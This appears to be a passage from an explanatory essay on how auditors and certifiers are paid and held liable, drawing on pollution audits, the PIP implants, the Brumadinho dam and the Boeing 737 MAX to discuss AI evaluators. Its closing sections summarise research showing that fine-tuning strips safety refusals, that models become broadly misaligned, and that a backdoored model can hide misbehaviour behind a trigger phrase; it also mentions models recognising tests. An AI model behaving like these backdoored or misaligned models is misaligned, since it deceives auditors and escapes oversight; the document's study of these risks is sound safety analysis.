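| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

The last two figures for the new system are the old system's figures minus the experiment's estimated effects. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported a suspicious number of plants just under the particulate limit.

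Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the new system had assigned it the plant. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms, since the same firms reported more honestly when doing so no longer lost them business.

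Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the board reserved its worst penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

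Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the board was likely to act on them. An AI evaluator that can only publish its findings, like METR at Anthropic, has no such board to act on them.

### Which part worked?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The researchers introduced the first three parts together, and the sample was too small to test each separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

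Pay for accuracy started a year later, so there is some evidence about its effect. At that point, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed that January. They also found tentative signs that a recent check made auditors more accurate at plants in the old system, where they had not expected one.

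In 2015, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board adopted random assignment of auditors. This was only one of the four parts of the package tested in the trial, which doesn't show how well it works without the others. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them. They roughly estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they call the figures far from definitive.

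### Car testers and factory auditors

Two larger studies without random assignment support the same conclusion. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle inspections at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New York caps the price of a test, so stations can attract drivers more easily by being lenient than by charging less.

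Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied auditors who check whether suppliers follow their customers' codes of conduct. The sample was nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers, according to a later summary of the study (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

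Neither study can fully rule out other explanations. For example, suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and neighbourhoods with many testing stations may have newer cars. Together with the Gujarat trial, though, they make it hard to believe that professional standards alone keep auditors honest. The New York study also suggests that training many more AI auditors would relieve the shortage but might make it easier for developers to find a lenient one, if they still chose their own auditors.

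### Proposals for paying AI auditors

AI companies and their critics have proposed some of the changes that the Gujarat trial tested. In its framework for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, perhaps through an industry fund. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. To prevent "evaluator shopping", an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

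Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who also favours a pooled fund, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. This would be a weaker form of the repeat readings used in Gujarat.

Miles Brundage of AVERI and his colleagues also suggest a pooled fund for audits at their third assurance level. Customers could pay for audits too. In the supply-chain study, buyers paid for audits of companies they depended on, and a bank or hospital group that planned to give an AI agent wide permissions could do the same. It would have a strong reason to want the truth, but each customer would also have a reason to wait for another to pay, as investors did with credit ratings.

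None of this is in place for the companies' embedded evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and it pays Accenture directly in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. A pooled fund would end the direct payment but would not change that business relationship.

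METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on donors to fund salaries and on AI companies for access and computing credits, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

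The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators shows how hard it is to write a rule for this. According to The Straits Times, the researchers ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. No contract makes METR's access or credits depend on its findings, but a company that dislikes a report can offer less of both next time. A pooled fund could buy credits, but not access to an unreleased model unless the law required the developer to grant it.

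The Gujarat plants were in principle required to give auditors access, but in each year 26% to 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. The researchers found signs that the dirtiest plants in the old system were especially likely not to file. A fund for AI audits could have the same problem if the companies with the most to hide could decline an audit.

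### Checking a judgement about an AI system

The Gujarat system worked partly because a second person could measure pollution from the same chimney ten days later. The two readings would rarely match exactly because pollution varies from day to day, but over many plants an auditor who invented numbers would stand out. But an auditor who concludes that an AI system deserves less oversight is mostly making a prediction about rare failures, and no instrument can check whether that prediction was right.

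A regulator could pay a second auditor to repeat the work and reward the first for agreeing. But this could reward auditors for doing nothing. Suppose a share *u* of models is untrustworthy, and that each auditor who does the work catches a share *d* of those and never raises a false alarm. If the two auditors' misses are independent, they will disagree about this share of all models:

2 × *u* × *d* × (1 − *d*)

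An auditor who skips the work and approves every model disagrees with the second auditor only when the second auditor catches a problem, which happens for a share *u* × *d* of models. Doing the work therefore earns a better score only if *d* is above one half. If 10% of models are untrustworthy and each working auditor detects 22% of them, the rate an AI investigator achieved on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the working auditor would disagree with the second auditor on about 3.4 of every 100 models. The idle auditor would disagree on about 2.2 and so would get the bonus.

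Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could avoid this by rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, which it can judge without knowing whether their conclusions are true. But a well-argued report can leave out the decisive evidence, as the AI auditor's report did in the game with planted saboteurs, so raters would also need to see the transcripts.

Planted flaws are a better substitute for the second chimney reading. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An agency could add deliberately flawed models to an auditor's ordinary work and base part of the auditor's pay on the results. It could also include clean models, so that false alarms reduce the auditor's pay. The secret would be hard to keep, because an auditor who spends months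 inside a company, reading its logs and talking to its engineers, would probably notice that one of the models had no history there.

An AI system is also harder to test by surprise than an industrial plant. In both audit systems, plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day, so the researchers made the repeat visits unannounced. Unannounced visits would stop an AI company from preparing for them, but the model could still recognise that it was being tested.

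### Enough auditors to draw from

In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms audited plants in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. The work was standard enough that any certified team could audit almost any plant. But the few organisations that can examine a frontier AI company specialise, so assigning them at random might send biosecurity experts to inspect a system for monitoring coding agents.

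A small pool also weakens the main benefit of random assignment. In Gujarat, an auditor had little reason to fear angering a plant with a bad report, since the next assignment would probably be elsewhere. If an agency randomly assigned each developer one of three qualified evaluators every year, each evaluator would return to the same developer every three years on average, and would still have reason to stay on good terms with the staff whose help it would need.

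Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as one clearly does at an AI company. The Hugging Face investigators needed days to learn the agents' jargon alone. But the supply-chain study found that auditors returning to a supplier reported fewer violations, so an auditor who stays long enough to learn the business might also become friendly with the client. Using two evaluators with overlapping terms could limit this risk, but would require twice as many evaluators.

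Money is probably the smaller obstacle. If a moderate audit costs $1 million and a second team repeats one in five, the average cost rises to only $1.2 million. Repeats are most useful for the parts of an audit that resemble a pollution reading. For the coding agent, a second team could check whether the agent really lacks the password to the customer database, and the agency could reasonably dock the first team's pay for getting this wrong. But if the two teams disagreed about whether dropping the engineer's review added half a percent or two percent to the yearly risk, the agency would have no third reading to use in deciding which team to pay.

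## Liability of certifiers: breast implants and the Brumadinho dam

Even when nobody can check an auditor's judgement in advance, a court may examine it after someone has been hurt. In theory, auditors who expect to pay damages for careless work will take more care from the start, without a regulator having to repeat their checks. Cases involving two separate German certification companies show how this has worked in practice. TÜV Rheinland certified a manufacturer that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary declared a mining dam near the town of Brumadinho stable four months before it collapsed and killed 272 people, including two unborn children.

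### Who can sue

Suppose a certifier wrongly approves the coding agent for unsupervised work, a hospital buys the agent because of the certificate, and the agent then corrupts patients' records. The developer, the hospital and the patients may all be harmed, but their chances of successfully suing the certifier differ a lot.

The developer can sue the certifier most easily because the two have a contract. But it has the least reason to sue, because it wanted the approval and the contract may limit what the certifier owes. A developer that hid the flaw would also have little basis for complaining that the certifier relied on what it was told.

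The hospital relied on a certificate that someone else paid for. New York's highest court considered a similar claim in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An audit firm had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent, and had given the importer 32 copies of the balance sheet to show to lenders and others. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let one of those lenders sue for negligence. He feared that a single mistake could make auditors liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The lender could still sue for fraud, which might include certifying figures without any genuine belief in them.

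The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, was similarly cautious in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company whose audited accounts showed a profit when it had made a loss. The Lords held that auditors write their statutory report to help shareholders as a group supervise the managers, and owe no duty of care to investors who use it to decide what to buy. To establish a new duty of care, a claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship with the defendant was close enough, and that a duty would be fair, just and reasonable.

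The patients never saw the certificate. Courts are more sympathetic to such people if they suffer physical harm, though the House of Lords rejected a claim of this kind in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995). A surveyor for a ship classification society, which certifies ships as seaworthy, let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and it sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million. The Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because shipping already had a settled system of insurance and partly because societies afraid of lawsuits might turn down urgent surveys. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal allowed a passenger injured in a light aircraft to sue the inspector who had passed it as airworthy.

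American courts have allowed some claims against product testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let a man injured by an exploding extinguisher sue Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, even someone who never saw the certificate may win if the tester's carelessness increased the danger or the manufacturer relied on the tester's work.

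A patient who received the wrong drug because of the corrupted records would therefore have a fair chance of being heard. The case would be much weaker for a patient who lost only money or privacy, which are the losses a coding agent is most likely to cause.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. According to Reuters, it passed off industrial silicone as the much more expensive medical kind until it closed in 2010. EU law required a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state, to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland.

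A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The EU Court of Justice recorded in its *Schmitt* judgment (2017) that TÜV Rheinland's inspectors had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never examined its business records or had the implants tested. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine business records or have devices tested, but that once they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step needed to find out. It also held that their work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

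Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim four months later because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had received such a warning. In another PIP case in 2020, the court accepted that a patient could in principle sue a notified body for neglecting its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court.

A French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where judges found the company negligent in May 2021 (Protard and Lough, *France*, 2021). In a separate case, a lower court had ordered the company to pay a €60 million deposit towards compensation for 20,000 women (Medical Xpress,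 2018).

In February 2021, judges in Aix-en-Provence rejected TÜV Rheinland's claim that the fraud was "undetectable". According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), they held that the certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. This is a simple check. To use invented figures, a factory making 100,000 implants of 300 grams each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so a certifier should question invoices for only 10 tonnes. The judges awarded more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, or about €39 million in total.

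In 2024, 14 years after PIP closed, the Cour de cassation confirmed in two rulings that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by particular facts, that might have exposed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) summarise the rulings in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites them.

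The difference between the two countries affects deterrence. A certifier that must investigate only after seeing a warning has a reason not to look for warnings. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors never opened the purchase records, so they could not see the discrepancy in them. Under the same rule, an AI auditor would face less legal risk if it read a summary instead of the transcripts, which might contain something that obliged it to investigate further. This advantage is smaller under the French approach, where liability depends on what a careful certifier would have found.

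EU lawmakers acted before the courts had settled what certifiers must do. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. With such a rule, certifiers know in advance exactly what they must do, whereas TÜV Rheinland learned what the French courts expected of it long after its last visit to PIP.

### The Brumadinho dam

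The dam at the Córrego do Feijão iron mine, owned by the mining company Vale, held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing ore. According to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), Brazilian mine owners must give the regulator a stability declaration from a specialised auditor twice a year, and must halt operations at the dam if they can't. TÜV SÜD's declaration was therefore close to an approval, although Vale had hired the auditor.

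Engineers express a slope's margin as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength resisting a slide ÷ load driving it

A slope with a factor of safety of 1 is about to fail. In its August 2018 audit, TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 against the tailings suddenly liquefying. Emerman (2019), in *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam*, explains that the company considered the dam stable because any factor above 1.05 covered possible errors in the method of calculation. Canadian guidelines recommend at least 1.5. The larger margin allows for engineers' incomplete knowledge of the tailings, which Emerman considers the real source of error. With a factor of 1.09, the dam fails if its true strength is 8.3% below the estimate, while with 1.5 it fails if the true strength is a third below.

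TÜV SÜD had good reason to doubt its estimate. The calculation depended on water-pressure readings that the audit questioned, some of which put the water above the surface of the dam. Earlier audits had reported blocked drains, damage by cows and siphons installed upside down, and nobody had corrected these problems. The audit made 17 recommendations and concluded that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability, according to Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Knew Its Tailings Dam Had Higher Risk of Collapse* (2019). Vale said it had attended to all the recommendations. Anyone who read all 126 pages of the audit could have seen how weak the evidence was, but the declaration gave only the positive conclusion.

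On 25 January 2019, the slope collapsed in less than ten seconds, and about three quarters of the stored tailings poured out within five minutes. An expert panel concluded that the dam had been "marginally stable" and failed because of slow internal movement combined with heavy rain (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019, *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*). Neither the instruments on the dam nor a drone flown over it a week earlier had shown any sign of distress. This helps TÜV SÜD a little, since its engineers had no visible warning to miss, but it also means that the safety margin in the calculation was nearly the only protection.

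According to iG, state prosecutors in Brazil believe that internal emails from May 2018 show that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD* reports that the claimants in Germany say staff had warned of losing Vale's business if they refused. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* summarises a further accusation that the engineers switched to faulty calculation methods so that the dam would pass.

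TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that they followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that the German parent company took no part in issuing them. It also points out that a government inspection in November 2018 raised no safety concerns.

Nearly eight years later, no court has settled who is right:

- In Brazil, a criminal trial began in February 2026 against 16 people and the two companies. Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports that the people face charges of aggravated homicide. In June, a higher court unanimously refused to halt the prosecutions of three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale. Hearings extend into 2027.
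- In a civil case in Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million. German judges must apply Brazilian law, because the harm occurred there. They scheduled three days of witness hearings for December 2026, and iG expects a decision only in 2027.
- Munich prosecutors have been investigating a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 but had not charged him by December 2026. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by a human rights group that supports the complaint, warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

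Such cases are slow because the court has to reconstruct old conversations, here from 2018, to decide whether the parent company, which has most of the money, was involved. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff showed a German engineer a presentation about their concerns, and that the decision to certify followed. At the first December hearing, one of the Brazilian engineers testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague, according to dpa's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*.

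Experts don't agree on the cause either. Brazil's Federal Police blamed drilling that injected water into the dam, but the expert panel's simulations had ruled out drilling on the day of the collapse as the cause. The claimants argue that the cause matters less than the evacuations, restrictions and public warnings that would have followed a refusal to certify the dam. Vale had stopped adding waste in 2016, so halting operations alone would not have made the dam much safer, but it could have kept people out of the dam's path.

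There is some evidence that the aftermath made other auditors more cautious. In April 2019, Brazil's mining agency shut down dozens of dams that lacked a favourable declaration. But police had arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers that January, and the collapse had just shown how dangerous such dams could be, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the caution came from fear of paying damages, fear of prison or a better understanding of the danger.

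### When paying damages is cheaper than a deeper audit

A certifier that expects to lose money in court may still find that more care isn't worth the cost. Suppose a certified AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and victims would then have a 20% chance of winning against the certifier. The certifier has a 1% chance of paying. If the law or a contract caps the award at $50 million, its expected cost is at most $0.5 million. A deeper audit that costs an extra $1 million would lose the certifier money even if it removed the risk entirely.

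For everyone else, the deeper audit could be a bargain. If the disaster would do $2 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million (5% of $2 billion), and an audit that prevented only a tenth of it would save $10 million. The auditor spends more only if

Δ*q* × min(*H*, *K*, *W*) > *c*

where Δ*q* is the reduction in its chance of having to pay, *H* the harm, *K* the cap, *W* the most the auditor can pay and *c* the cost of the extra work. Delay weakens the incentive further. At 7% interest, $50 million paid in ten years' time is worth about $25 million today, so the expected cost falls to $0.25 million.

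Abolishing the cap does nothing if *W* is the smallest of the three. An auditor with $30 million loses $30 million and goes bankrupt whether it owes $50 million or $2 billion. Even the $71 million that donors pledged to METR in 2026 is about a tenth of what the Munich claimants want from TÜV SÜD. After a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies discuss, no auditor could pay more than a tiny share of the damages, and there might be no functioning court to order payment.

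This calculation leaves out the loss of reputation, which destroyed Arthur Andersen much faster than damages could have. It also treats the audit firm and its employees as one party. The Brazilian prosecutions threaten the engineers who signed off on the dam, and an individual may fear prison far more than an employer fears an award that its insurer will pay. But prosecutors usually have to prove that someone knew of the danger or was reckless about it, so the threat of prosecution does little to make an honest but superficial auditor more thorough.

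To make AI developers pay damages before a catastrophe happens, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become much worse. Courts could extend the idea to auditors. It would help only with dangers that are preceded by some smaller warning, and the dam collapse was not.

### The rating agencies' refusal in 2010

Certifiers can also respond to liability by withdrawing. For decades, credit rating agencies were exempt from the rule that makes experts liable for errors in the documents used to sell securities. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption in July 2010. Investors could then sue an agency that had consented to a prospectus quoting its rating, just as they could sue an accountant who had vouched for the figures.

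The agencies refused to consent. Another rule required the sellers of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from car loans, for example) to disclose in the prospectus any rating that the sale depended on. Without the agencies' consent, companies could not legally make such sales to the public, and new issues stopped. Within days, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm in a letter that they would not enforce the disclosure rule for six months. In November, they extended the promise indefinitely.

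The rating agencies won because there were only three big ones, all three refused to let prospectuses quote their ratings, and sellers needed those ratings immediately. None of the agencies did what deterrence theory would predict, which is to offer more careful ratings for a higher fee. Although the agencies had lost their exemption from liability, investors could not use their new right to sue because the prospectuses did not quote the ratings.

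S&P and Moody's did eventually pay to settle claims by the US government and groups of states over their mortgage ratings. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Those cases depended on governments that could demand internal documents and were willing to litigate for years. The governments mainly claimed that the agencies had misled people about how independent their ratings were, which is easier to prove than that an honest rating should have been lower.

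### Liability and protection for AI audits

As first proposed in 2025, SB 813, California's law on AI auditors, would have rewarded developers of certified models by protecting them in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 gives them much less protection. Under that version, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, as quoted by Mondaq. According to Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

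An audit could also count against the company. If the auditor of the coding agent had warned that the monitor missed one harmful action in ten, and the company had dismissed the engineer anyway, the victims' lawyers would want to show the jury that warning. Since the audits are voluntary, a company that expects bad findings may choose not to commission one. The signed text still improves on the original, because judges can consider how good the audit was.

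In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that developers who submit to government-licensed private certifiers should be shielded from some lawsuits over what users do with their models. The argument for stronger protection of this kind, known as a safe harbour, is reasonable. Developers would get legal certainty, and the public would benefit from standards written by people who understand the technology rather than by juries after an accident.

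But a safe harbour also makes a certificate valuable to the developer even if it is inaccurate. If a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and a certificate would remove $8 million of that, it will gladly pay a lenient certifier $1 million. The harm still occurs, and the victims bear the $8 million themselves. Banks likewise had reason to want triple-A ratings even when they were inaccurate, because the ratings reduced their capital requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This objection would be weaker if the safe harbour moved the victims' claims to the certifier or an insurer and ended when the developer concealed evidence or changed the system.

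Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who had a reason to want honest tests because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings. An AI insurer could likewise insist on an audit, choose the auditor and charge more for an agent that works without review. Insuring the auditor, however, can weaken the incentive to audit carefully. If the insurer covers the damages and charges every auditor the same premium, a careful auditor gains nothing from the extra $1 million of work.

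Insurance also works best when losses are frequent and separate, whereas one flaw in a widely used agent could bring claims from all its users at once. US nuclear law is a partial model. Each operator must buy a first layer of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that layer covers, all the operators contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would pay victims far more than any auditor could and give each developer a reason to object if a rival's auditor was too lenient.

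The main objection to making AI auditors liable is that they might soon all quit. The rating agencies' refusal in 2010 makes this fear credible, and the House of Lords had a similar worry about ship surveyors. An AI evaluator with 35 staff and no audit fees would be foolish to risk bankruptcy over an approval. If only large firms could bear the risk, the work would pass to companies such as Accenture, which have more money and often more business to protect. The auditors who stayed might also refuse every doubtful case.

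Narrower liability would address most of this. Auditors could be immune for honest errors of judgement but fully liable for claiming to have done tests they skipped, hiding contrary evidence or certifying something they did not believe. Cardozo made roughly this distinction in 1931, and an insurer could price the risk because an honest auditor largely controls it. However, an auditor who openly used a weak standard would also escape liability. TÜV SÜD's defence is that it followed Brazilian standards, and courts would have even fewer settled standards to apply to AI auditors.

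## Certificates after a change: the Boeing 737 MAX and updated AI models

A certificate describes the product its issuer examined, but the manufacturer may change that product soon afterward. Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because some airliners stay in production for half a century and their makers keep modifying them. The regulators' system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people.

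### An amendment to a 1967 certificate

In the United States, every airliner design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the first 737 in 1967. In 2011, Airbus had a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737 instead. In March 2017, the FAA approved the MAX, the twelfth variant of the original 737, by amending the old certificate.

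The Changed Product Rule determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards. The changed parts and any parts the change affects normally must, while the rest can keep to older standards. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is "substantial", which the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) defines as so extensive that the FAA must examine nearly the whole design again. The rule avoids a lot of unnecessary work, since new engines, for example, rarely affect the doors.

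The MAX's engines sat further forward and higher than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airliners don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could do this repeatedly and relied on a single sensor. An earlier MCAS, on an Air Force tanker, had at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and could be switched off by pulling back on the stick. On the Lion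 Air flight that crashed in October 2018, false readings set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

### What the FAA did not know

Insurance Journal reports that a May 2012 briefing for the FAA mentioned MCAS in only two lines of 482 slides. The following year, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing colleague authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan.

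On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

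Boeing also withheld a worrying test result. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's documents gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time. No rule specifically required the company to report the slower response.

According to Courthouse News, FAA employees involved in test flights knew about the redesign, but the certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing maintains that it told regulators many times. Both accounts could be true, because the information reached separate groups in fragments. But AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general found Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes. By November 2016, the FAA had also delegated 79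 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress had encouraged such delegation.

In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff blamed the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". A panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, was more restrained but found much the same weaknesses. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The rule had worked for separate changes, but not for their cumulative effects or for how they interacted with the crew and the rest of the aircraft. MCAS also relied on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft, and Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessment as it gave the software more power.

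### The rules after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act bars the FAA from letting a manufacturer certify a critical new feature until the FAA has validated the assumptions about how people will respond to it (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure Democrats, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, 2020). It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information (Senator Cantwell's office, *Title V ACSAA Section By Section*). The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a rule proposed in 2024, would continue this duty after certification. The MAX returned to service with an MCAS that compares two sensors.

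The basic framework survived, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended updating the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs, and still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026, nine years after the FAA approved the MAX. By then, an FAA committee had submitted 14 recommendations on the rule and received further tasks. One was to find objective criteria for distinguishing a "substantial" change from a "significant" one, and so for deciding when a modified aircraft counts as a new one.

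The FAA is also under pressure to move faster. In *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026), it proposed making certification of new and changed aircraft cheaper and quicker, while keeping the aircraft at least as safe as current rules require.

### What can change in an AI system

Boeing took about five years to get the MAX certified. A company can change an AI agent in an afternoon, and in several ways:

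- The developer can replace or retrain the model's weights, often without changing the product's name.
- A customer can fine-tune the model on its own examples.
- Either can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- The agent can get new tools, such as web search or a password to a database.
- The same agent can move to a new setting, with different users and more serious consequences if it errs.

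UK AISI lists new tools, model updates and fine-tuning among the reasons to test a released model again. It also lists outside developments, because other people may find new ways to draw abilities out of a model that its developer has not changed.

MCAS went through changes that closely resemble several of these. It moved from a military tanker to a passenger jet, gained wider permissions, and lost the second sensor that might have caught its errors.

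### Small changes with large effects

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that a small amount of additional training can undo a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

An attacker would do this on purpose, but a customer could also weaken a certified model's safeguards while trying only to make it more useful. Fine-tuning the same model on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions and answers raised its rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, which is the more troubling result for a certifier. These models are now old, and developers have since added protections to their fine-tuning services, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems.

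In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not responsible.

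The altered model still refused most openly harmful requests, so an auditor using a standard test of refusals could have missed the problem. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. Anyone who tested that version without the phrase would have found that it seemed normal.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the finding with other datasets in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found internal features that help reveal and control the effect, and reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples. An auditor who knows about emergent misalignment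 can therefore look for it, but has to do so after the fine-tuning.

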